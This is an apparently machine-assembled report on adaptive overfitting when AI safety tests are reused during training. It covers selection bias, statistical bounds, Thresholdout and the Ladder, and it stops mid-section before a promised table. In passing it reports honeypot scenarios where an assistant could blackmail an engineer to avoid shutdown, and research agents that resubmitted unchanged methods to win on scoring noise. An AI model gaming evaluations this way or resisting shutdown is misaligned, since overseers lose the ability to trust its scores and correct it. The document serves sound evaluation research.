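# Adaptive overfitting to held-out safety tests that are reused during AI training

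## What is a held-out safety test, and how does it stop being held out?

A held-out safety test checks an AI model for unsafe behaviour using prompts, scenarios or audits that the developer keeps out of the model's training data. It is meant to show how the model behaves in cases its training did not cover. A chatbot that refuses the hundred dangerous requests in its training data may have learned to refuse dangerous requests in general, or only those hundred. The developer can tell which only by testing it on requests from outside the training data.

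Held-out tests are older than safety testing. Machine learning researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. They can do whatever they like with the training set ("anything goes", as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it), and they use the test set to rank the models. This works as long as the test set has not influenced how the models were developed. If a researcher tests a model, adjusts it in response to the result and tests it again on the same set, the test has begun to influence the model, even if no test item is in the training data. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a test score that comes from earlier choices based on results from the same test. When developers run a safety test throughout training and keep the changes that score well, the score can overstate how safe the model is.

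### The score and the true failure rate

Suppose a test contains 200 requests for help with a crime, and a model complies with six of them. Its score is a failure rate of 3%. The developer cares about a different number, the true failure rate: how often the model would comply across all requests of that kind, including the ones nobody wrote down. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give the standard notation. Write D for the whole population of cases and S for the sample that makes up the test. Then:

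L_D = the probability that the model fails on a random case from D

L_S = the number of cases in S on which the model fails, divided by the number of cases in S

For their image classifiers a failure was a wrong label. For a safety test it is an unsafe response.

L_S estimates L_D with a random error that shrinks as the test grows. For a test of 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one percentage point either way. Safety tests can be far smaller. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes its main misalignment score from 44 prompts. If 44 cases are independent, a model that fails none of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 6.6%, by the usual 95% bound.

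This arithmetic also requires the model to be independent of the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the estimate is valid because the predictor does not depend on the holdout data, but that in practice analysts rarely use a holdout set only once. They list ordinary ways this dependence arises, including tuning a model's settings, checking when to stop training, and making decisions after seeing earlier results.

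The results of a development test guide training choices, whereas a developer runs a final test only after making all of those choices. Some papers call the development test a validation set or a hill-climbing benchmark. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, for example, contestants could consult a public ranking throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, settled the final order (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

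Whether a benchmark is a held-out test or a validation set depends on how researchers use it, not on the items in it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure and never saw an additional benchmark that was held out. The researchers then picked, from the leading methods, the one with the best held-out score for further testing. As they acknowledge, this choice made the held-out benchmark a validation set. Only Petri, an automated audit, remained a test, because they had not used it to select anything.

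### Three forms of safety test

The simplest held-out safety test is a fixed set of prompts. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how benign fine-tuning can damage a model's safety, tested snapshots (versions of a model saved during training) on AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, three public collections of harmful requests. It reports how often the models failed to refuse and how harmful a second model rated their answers.

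A honeypot evaluation stages a scenario in which a model could misbehave and records whether it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In one, the assistant can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model holds many simulated conversations with another and scores its conduct. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models this way, an agent based on Anthropic's own model, Claude, invented unusual settings and produced thousands of long interactions in them. Staff then assessed the results with help from Claude's summaries.

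An audit can generate new conversations for every run, so it gives a model fewer fixed items to memorise. Reuse can still make its results less reliable. If the auditing model, its instructions and its list of suspect behaviours stay the same, a developer who retrains until the audit finds no problems has fitted their model to that auditor.

### How test results get into a model

In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and shape its behavior with example answers and rewards. They do this in rounds, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues illustrate most of the steps.

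The developer begins by training a snapshot. Well-known public tests may have influenced even this first snapshot. Researchers take design choices from published work, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis* points out, and the people who published that work presumably chose the best-scoring of many models.

Then the developer runs the tests. Kutasov and colleagues started from a misalignment rate of 22%, averaged over three honeypots that tested for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. If nobody has yet changed the model in response to those honeypots, that figure is an ordinary estimate with the usual sampling error.

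A held-out test starts to leak information when somebody reads the results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set, in which the k-th model can incorporate at least k − 1 bits of information about how the earlier models performed. A safety team that reads transcripts gets much more than one bit per model, because it learns which scenario set off the behaviour and what reason the model gave.

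Developers then change the training data or the reward. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. The rate fell only to 15%. They then varied the instructions given to the model for writing the example answers, and the variant with the best honeypot score brought the rate down to about 3%.

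A larger version of this dataset, with about 85 million tokens (word fragments), brought the misalignment rate to about 1%. So did a very different dataset, 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations contain no honeypots. But the team also used the misalignment rate to evaluate its recipe for them, and found that the rate rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers. A developer who keeps a step for that reason has let the test shape the training data, even though none of the data comes from the test.

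Training again then carries the information into the model, because the changes to the new snapshot are based partly on the last score. The new snapshot is no longer independent of the test items, so its score on the same honeypots is less trustworthy than the first score was.

Finally, the developer chooses a snapshot, and the last is not always the safest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve snapshots of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In its instruction-following branch, the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. On AILuminate, another safety benchmark, the figures were 4.8% and 9.8%. Such results give a developer a reason to go back to the earlier snapshot. But some of the difference may be due to chance, and choosing the snapshot with the lowest score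 favors snapshots that scored low by chance.

That matters more when the test is small. *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on safety training for AI agents that act in simulated surroundings, uses the same 32 tasks to select each method's snapshot and to report its results on familiar kinds of task. It discloses that there was no separate development split. With 32 tasks, one lucky success raises a score by about three percentage points.

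Selecting the best of several scores can raise the result even when training contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues found some of their agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher number from noise in the scoring, and discarded those runs as cheating. A human team benefits from the same noise when it trains many near-identical models in good faith and keeps the one that scores highest.

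In this report, a "look" is any occasion when a test result informs a decision about training or release. A round of post-training can involve several looks at the same test.

### Four explanations for a misleading score

Adaptive overfitting is only one possible reason that a model passes its held-out tests and then misbehaves in use. Developers can detect it with a fresh test set of new items that they collect by the same procedure as the old ones and have not yet used for any decision. A model that has overfit to the old items will tend to do worse on the new ones.

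Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 models, describes a public dataset for preference training that turned out to use prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The developers therefore left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving the affected models. A single training run is enough for contamination to occur, even if developers never see the test results, and the natural check is to search the training data. The distinction between contamination and adaptive overfitting blurs when developers write new training scenarios from the test's template, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

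Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases in two tests, or between a test and real use. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too. The fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard evaluation, but it showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions when given a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that resembled the coding data. The standard evaluation could have missed this even if it had never been used before.

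A test may also measure the wrong thing, and so lack what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls construct validity. For example, a model that apologises and then supplies a dangerous recipe may pass a test that counts refusals. Adding or replacing items of the same type will not fix this. *Safety Offset Learning* reports a separate grade for harmfulness, which is a partial check.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypot-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots but not on a held-out automated audit. Adaptive overfitting may have contributed, but distribution shift alone could also explain the result, because the audit contained different kinds of situations from the honeypots. Testing on new honeypots of the original kind would help distinguish these explanations.

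### The gap between two scores as a sum

Recht and colleagues needed to make this separation when they rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, and found lower accuracy on the new images. Let S′ be the fresh test set and D′ the population it in fact samples, which may differ from D however carefully the researchers copy the old procedure. The difference between the two scores is then a sum of three parts:

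L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

In words: old score minus new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + ordinary sampling gap.

The adaptivity gap is the score on the old test minus the true failure rate for cases of the old kind. For a model with no connection to S, this gap would be sampling error alone, with no systematic bias. Repeated looks at the old test push the gap below zero, because the test then understates how often the model fails. The distribution gap is the change in the true failure rate from the old kind of case to the new, and it doesn't depend on chance. The ordinary sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the error due to which items happened to be in the fresh set. The blog post *train test split* (2025) reports that Recht similarly divides overfitting into statistical, adaptive and contextual kinds, where "contextual"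 refers to differences in the new data.

A model might fail on 2% of an old safety test and 6% of a fresh one, which makes the left side of the equation −4 percentage points. That difference could come from an adaptivity gap of −3 and a distribution gap of −1, or from an adaptivity gap of −1 and a distribution gap of −3. Nobody can observe L_D or L_D′ directly, so a single model's scores cannot show how large each gap is. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models of different ages.

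Two of the four problems have no separate term in the equation. Contamination is included in the adaptivity gap, since Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test set as the extreme case of that gap. If a test measures the wrong thing, the equation doesn't show it, because both scores measure the same wrong thing.

### Held out from the data, held out from the decisions

A transfer claim is a developer's claim that safety training improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. The usual evidence is a good score on a held-out test. A test can be held out from the data, meaning that none of its items are in the training set, or held out from the decisions, meaning that none of its results influenced a choice about the model. Developers usually state only that the test was held out from the data.

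An agent that never sees a benchmark's test items can't memorise them, but selecting methods by their benchmark scores can still overfit the benchmark. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that each of their search agents "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark". They acknowledge the selection problem in the same paper, where they warn that the best of roughly 150 scored methods has an upward bias.

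Some papers do address the second property. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a protocol against "model-selection leakage" in which the researchers chose snapshots using a separate 5% of their prompts and ran the reported benchmarks only on the finished models. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which covers a detector of safety failures in conversations, the team also froze the alarm threshold before using the test set. Rules like these keep test results from influencing the choice of snapshot or threshold. By themselves, they do not keep those results from influencing the method's design if a team compared earlier versions of it on the same benchmarks.

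Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, did not examine their unseen tests while developing their models, so that they could check afterwards how far their decisions had overfitted. The unseen tests covered every core skill except safety. The separation between development tests and held-out tests can also be incomplete. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes some overlap between its development suite for long texts and the suite it kept back for the final models, though mostly in the easier tasks.

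The conversations in the advice dataset of Kutasov and colleagues are very unlike the honeypots, so the low honeypot rate after training on them is evidence of transfer. But that rate is also a development score, because the team used honeypots to compare its datasets. Choosing among a modest number of datasets is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to about 1%, unless the test was tiny. It could more easily explain a difference of a percentage point or two between rival datasets. The advice-trained model also had the best overall misbehaviour score of the experimental models on an older automated audit. This is better evidence of transfer, provided the audit had not also guided the choice of data.

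## How much can picking the best-scoring model inflate its score?

Suppose a developer trains 50 variants of a model, then runs the same safety test on each and keeps the one with the fewest failures. All 50 were trained before any were tested, so the scores couldn't have influenced training, and each score on its own is an unbiased estimate of that variant's true failure rate. But the selected variant's score tends to understate its true failure rate, because choosing the lowest score favours variants that got lucky on the test. Using each result to guide the next attempt can make this worse, but the effect of selection alone can be worked out with a fairly short calculation.

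### The noise in a single score

If a model fails on a random prompt with probability p, and a test has n independent prompts, the measured failure rate typically misses p by one standard error:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for tests of language models. With a true failure rate of 10% and 200 prompts, the standard error s is 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96s, or about 4 points, either way.

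The formula underestimates the standard error when a test contains groups of related prompts. MGSM, a mathematics test, repeats the same 250 problems in several languages. When Miller allowed for this repetition, the standard error rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. Some safety tests have a similar structure. A test that puts 20 dangerous requests into ten jailbreak templates each (wordings meant to get past a refusal) has 200 prompts but may be little more informative than a test with 20. The calculations below assume independent prompts, so they understate the noise in tests like that.

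### The best of k scores

Now suppose all 50 variants have the same true failure rate, 10%. The developer's changes made no difference, so the scores differ only by chance.

With 200 prompts, each score is roughly normally distributed around 10%. The probability that a normal variable falls more than z standard errors below its mean is less than e^(−z²/2). Among k candidates, the expected number this low is therefore less than k·e^(−z²/2), a bound that equals 1 when z = √(2 ln k). For large k, the best score is about √(2 ln k) standard errors below the true rate.

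For the numbers of candidates that a developer is likely to compare, this is too high. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* treats it as an upper bound and calls it "hopelessly inaccurate" in small samples. A table from the University of Washington lists more exact values for up to 39 candidates. For more than that, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides a formula, (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴. Multiplying by the standard error of 2.1 points converts these values into percentage points:

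| Candidates (k) | Expected lead of the best score, in standard errors | √(2 ln k) | Expected lead in points (200 prompts, 10% failure rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3.17 | 5.6 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten adds 3.3 points, and increasing it to 150 adds only 2.3 more.

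With 50 candidates, the best variant should show a failure rate of about 5.2% under a normal approximation. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives an average of 11 failures, or 5.5%. A developer who had made no progress would see the failure rate fall by almost half.

A confidence interval doesn't help if the developer calculates it as though the winner were the only model tested. For 11 failures in 200 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 8.7%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The interval misses the true rate whenever the winner has 13 failures or fewer, which happens in about 95% of such searches instead of the intended 5%.

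### A bound that covers every candidate

The developer can account for selection by using a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech apply Hoeffding's inequality to an error rate measured on a validation set. For a single model chosen before the test, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the score by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test examples.

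With k models, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is no greater than the sum of the k separate probabilities. This step is called the union bound, and it gives:

P(some true failure rate exceeds its score by ε or more) ≤ k·e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin that the developer should add to the winning score:

ε = √(ln(k/0.05)/(2n))

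On 200 prompts, the margin is 8.7 points for one model and 13.1 points for the best of 50. These margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where the noise is greatest. At a failure rate of 10%, the actual errors are much smaller.

The formula is more useful for showing how large a test needs to be. A margin of two points requires about 3,700 prompts for one model, 8,600 for 50 models and 14,400 for 5,000 models. The required size grows only logarithmically with the number of models, k, so a test with many thousands of prompts can be used to compare a great many models. The models need not be independent of each other, but the developer has to choose them all before looking at any result. Most safety tests are much smaller.

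### Passing with no failures

A stricter developer might release only a model that passes every prompt. If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 2% of the time passes all 200 prompts with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

A clean pass by one unselected model is thus fairly good evidence. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 prompts, the bound is 1.5%.

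Suppose instead that the developer has 50 independent variants, each with a true failure rate of 2%. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0176)⁵⁰, or 59%. A developer who then applies the rule of three to a variant that passed will conclude that it fails at most 1.5% of the time, when its true failure rate is 2%.

To correct for this, the developer divides the allowed 5% error among the candidates. With 50 candidates, solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05/50 gives an upper bound of 3.4% on p, more than twice the 1.5% from the rule of three.

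Published work often reports perfect scores. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to look up written safety rules when a request seemed risky. At all three model sizes, the final method scored 100% safe on JBB-Behaviours, which has 100 prompts, and on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Each evaluation was run once. If those scores had no influence on the choice of model, they support upper bounds of about 3% and 1% on the rate of unsafe responses. If the model was chosen as the best-scoring of 50 candidates, the bounds rise to 6.7% and 2.2%.

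Both bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. An untrained version of the method, on the smallest model, also scored 100% on both tests but gave unsafe answers to 19% of the 2,000 prompts in WildJailbreak. Perfect scores can also be too common to help choose between models. On JBB-Behaviours, 18 of the 24 combinations of model and method that Wang and colleagues compared scored 100%.

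### How much of the gain is real

So far we have assumed that every variant has the same true failure rate. In practice, some training changes make a model safer, and choosing the variant with the lowest measured failure rate then captures part of a real improvement.

Let the variants' true failure rates have a standard deviation of t around their average, and let the test add independent noise with standard deviation s. The scores then have variance t² + s², and only t² of that comes from real differences. If both distributions are roughly normal, the expected real advantage of a variant over the average variant is its apparent advantage multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

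t²/(t² + s²)

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the true rate on the score. The covariance between the two is t², because the noise is independent of the true rate, and the variance of the score is t² + s².

With s at 2.1 points, the share of an apparent gain that is real depends heavily on t. It is about 18% if the true rates differ by only about one point (t = 1) and about 85% if t is 5 points. A variant that scores 4 points better than average is probably truly better by 0.7 points if t is 1 and by 3.4 points if t is 5. The 85% figure is rougher because it assumes a normal distribution, and failure rates that average 10% and can't fall below zero don't follow one with a spread that wide.

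Picking the best-scoring variant is still worthwhile when t is small. With t = 1 and 50 variants, the winner scores about 5 points above average and is really about 1 point better, so picking it beats choosing at random. Reporting a 5-point gain would overstate the improvement.

A developer can estimate t² by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores. If 50 scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, t² is about 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.8, so t is about 0.9 and most of the observed variance is noise. With only five variants, this estimate is too unreliable to be much use. A larger test reduces the noise itself. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, s falls to 0.7 points, and if t = 1, the share of a gain that is real rises from 18% to 69%.

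The training recipes that Kutasov and colleagues compared on their honeypots had misalignment rates from about 1% to 19%, so real differences probably account for most of that range. Variants that differ only in a random seed or a small change of settings are likely to have a much smaller t. Published rankings also contain many small gaps. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model evaluations, re-examined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

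### Candidates that fail on the same prompts

The 4.8-point inflation and the 59% chance of a clean pass both assume that the 50 scores are independent. They usually aren't, because every variant answers the same prompts and variants of one model tend to fail on the same ones.

Suppose the noise in any two scores has correlation ρ. Each variant's error then has a part that all the variants share and a part of its own, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't help one variant win. Only the separate part contributes to the inflation, which shrinks to:

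expected lead in standard errors × s√(1 − ρ)

In the example with 50 variants, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 4.8 points to 3.4, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.5. If all 50 give identical answers, there is no inflation, because the developer has in effect tested one model. Correlation also lowers the chance of a clean pass. If all 50 variants fail on exactly the same prompts, the probability that at least one passes drops from 59% to 1.8%, the same as for a single variant.

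Miller uses the same correlation to compare two models more precisely. He subtracts their scores question by question, which cancels much of the shared noise, and he expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. A developer comparing similar variants should therefore replace s with s√(1 − ρ) in the shrinkage calculation, so more of the winner's lead is real. Each variant's score still contains the shared error, so if the 200 prompts happen to be easy, all 50 variants will look safer than they are.

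### Running the same model again

Even a single model can produce many different scores, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question)/n

Variance between questions comes from which prompts ended up in the test, while variance within a question comes from chance in how the model answers that prompt. Rerunning the test draws new answers to the same prompts, so only the within-question part changes.

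For example, a model might always refuse 160 of 200 prompts and comply with each of the other 40 half the time. Its expected failure rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between runs. If the developer tests this same model 50 times and keeps the best result, the score will be about 6.4%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often real models' answers to the same prompt change. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

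Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes some of this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and some to the judge. One model produced identical text across five runs on 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. For another model, this happened on only one prompt in 643.

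These figures can make total scores seem more variable than they are, because a prompt counts as changed if even one of its 20 labels differs, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for only 7% to 12% of prompts, so the example with 40 evenly balanced prompts is noisier than most of these models. Many changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of changing prompts fell from 25% to 11%. He didn't test larger models, which may be steadier.

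Still, every re-run that could replace an earlier score is another candidate. If a team suspects a glitch behind a bad result, runs the test again and keeps the better score, it has taken the best of two. Chen and colleagues caught agents doing this deliberately by resubmitting unchanged methods. Of 1,601 methods, 39 were excluded for cheating, and 26 of those were such re-runs. One agent called the practice "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and one lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard.

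The remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and average them all. In the example with 40 borderline prompts, averaging five runs cuts the re-run noise from 1.6 points to 0.7 and removes the chance to pick the best one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test. Averaging also doesn't reduce the luck in which prompts are in the test. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, even unlimited re-runs remove only two thirds of the variance.

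## How many times can a test set be reused when each result shapes the next attempt?

The bound for the best of k models holds only if the developer chose all k before seeing any result. In post-training, each new snapshot usually depends on the scores of earlier ones. Computer scientists study this problem as adaptive data analysis. They have shown how inaccurate test results can become after repeated use and designed ways of answering questions about a test set that limit the error.

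### A score of 60% from random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition rankings that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items, such as whether a request is dangerous, and the correct answers are secret. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Where a list scored below 50%, swap every yes and no, which lifts it above 50%.
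3. For each item, take the answer that most of the 100 lists give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists. Inverting them makes the attack a little stronger, because every submission then contributes a vote.

A random list scores 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, so after the swaps the lists average 51.3%. On any one item, each list therefore has a 51.3% chance of being right. That is a tiny advantage, but the majority of 100 such votes is right about 60% of the time. As long as k is well below n, the expected score is close to:

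1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n)

With 400 submissions the score reaches 69%, but it would be 50% on new items because the attacker has learned nothing about which requests are dangerous. Blum and Hardt simulated their version with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000.

Picking the best of 100 random lists would give about 54%. The other six points come from using the scores to build a new list.

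### Why the bound for fixed candidates fails

For 101 submissions on 1,000 items, the fixed-candidate bound gives a margin of 6.2 points. If all 101 were random lists chosen in advance, there would be at most a 5% chance that any of them scored above 56.2%, yet the attacker's last list does so in almost every run.

The first 100 lists stay within the bound, but the last one doesn't, because the attacker built it from results on the same items. For the union bound to cover the last list, it has to include every list the attacker might have submitted. The last list depends on 100 yes/no facts (whether each earlier list scored above half), so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Replacing 101 with 2¹⁰⁰ in the formula gives a margin of 19 points, which is larger than the observed 10.

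Dwork and colleagues state this as a general rule. If everything an analyst has learned from a test set fits into b bits, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a model chosen in advance. At 95% confidence, the margin for the next model is then:

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

The damage from reusing a test set depends on how much information about its items gets out. A developer can limit the damage by releasing less information or making the released results less precise.

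### Answers that hide individual items

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem in terms of statistical queries. A query is a function that assigns every possible case a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to estimate its average over the population to within a tolerance τ. For example, a model's failure rate is the average of a query that assigns 1 to each case the model fails and 0 to every other case.

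The required number of test items grows only like log m for m queries fixed in advance, as it does for fixed candidates. If each query can depend on earlier answers and the answers are exact averages, the number may have to grow in proportion to m, no better than collecting a fresh sample for every query. Adding random noise to each answer reduces the growth to about √m. With a more elaborate method, the number grows only as a power of log m, but the running time is proportional to the number of possible cases, which is enormous for data like text.

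It may seem odd that worse answers give better protection. The reason is differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. Let S* be the test set S with one item replaced. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such replacement and every set O of possible outputs:

P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S*) is in O)

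Suppose a developer chooses a model using only private answers about the test set. Replacing one test item with a fresh case from the same population changes the probability of choosing any particular model by a factor of at most e^ε, so the expected failure rates on the test item and the fresh case differ by at most that factor. With ε = 0.05, an average failure rate of 10% on fresh cases implies an average of at least 9.5% on test items. This argument covers only averages, but Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds with high probability.

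The protection holds whatever the developer does with the answers, because anything computed from private answers is still private. But it weakens with each answer. Replacing one item in n changes a score by at most 1/n, so noise with an average size of σ gives ε = 1/(σn) per answer. On 1,000 items, noise averaging two percentage points gives ε = 0.05. In the simplest accounting these values add up, so after 20 answers ε reaches 1, and the test score could understate the failure rate by a factor of 2.7.

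### Thresholdout

In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues save on this cost by answering from the holdout set only when necessary. The developer can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It has three settings: a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It works like this:

1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
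2. When the developer submits a model, check the budget. If none is left, refuse to answer.
3. Compute the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. Compare the difference between the two with the working threshold plus a new random amount.
5. If the difference is smaller, return the training score.
6. If it is larger, return the holdout score plus noise, deduct one from the budget and draw a new working threshold.

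If the threshold is 4 points and we ignore the noise, a developer whose model fails on 3% of training cases and 4% of holdout cases receives the answer 3%, and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the model instead fails on 11% of holdout cases, the answer is about 11% and the budget shrinks by one. Questions about models that generalise therefore do not reduce the budget. The number of questions can be exponential in n, provided that fewer than about n² of them concern models that have overfitted to the training set.

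Dwork and colleagues tested this on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally between training and holdout sets. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier. A developer does something similar when they try many datasets one at a time and then train on all the ones that seemed to help.

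The classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout set, but only 50% accurate on fresh data. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead of accessing the holdout set directly, the overfitting to the holdout set essentially disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about the 4-point threshold. In a second version, 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows the method can work outside its guarantee, at least against this one analyst.

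### The Ladder

A competition host has an easier task, since a ranking has to show only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of one point and a best failure rate of 6%, the displayed rate stays at 6% if a new model fails 5.4% of the time and changes to 5% if it fails 4.7% of the time.

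A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. To reconstruct everything the Ladder has revealed, one needs only the rounds in which the score improved and the new values. That takes far fewer bits than k separate scores, and counting them gives a bound on the error in the best score after k submissions:

P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen step, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This error barely grows with k, whereas the error from the majority-vote attack on exact scores grows as √k. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can reduce the error below order √(log k/n), even when the models are fixed in advance.

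The attack fails against the Ladder because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance. Among k random lists, only about log k set a record, so the attacker has few informative votes to combine. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to re-score the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed, so the restriction did very little harm to honest contestants.

If each team's account has its own Ladder, the teams can pool what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to teams at one company that share a safety test and each track their own best score.

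### A limit of about n² questions

No practical method can accurately answer an unlimited number of adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first such limit, which allowed as many as n³ queries for a test set of n cases. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to roughly n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method that accurately answers more adaptive queries than that must have a running time exponential in the number of attributes that describe a case. Adding noise to each answer already handles close to n² queries, so the limit can't be lowered much further.

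The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't give an accurate score for every model, and Thresholdout avoids it because most of its answers come from the training set.

These results describe only how the limit grows with n, and the constant factors they leave out are enormous for tests of realistic size. Without those factors, the n² limit would be 90,000 for a test with 300 items and 100 million for one with 10,000, and no developer looks at a safety test that often.

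### What the bounds guarantee for 300 and 10,000 items

Thresholdout's guarantee has explicit constants, though Dwork and colleagues don't intend them for direct use. With these constants, the guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout items for 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget of 1.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out a much tighter bound for the simpler method of adding normally distributed noise to every answer. If the noise has variance 1/(2n²ρ), then with probability 1 − β all k answers are within τ of the truth, where:

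τ = √( min over λ of [(2ρkn − ln(1 − λ))/λ] / (2nβ) ) + (1/(2n))·√(ln(4k/β)/ρ)

The first term covers overfitting and the second covers the noise itself. The table below shows this margin at 95% confidence, using the best ρ for each case. For comparison, it also shows the margins for cutting the test into k equal slices and using each slice once, for the Ladder with the best step size, and for a rule that returns only "pass" or "fail" and ends at the first pass.

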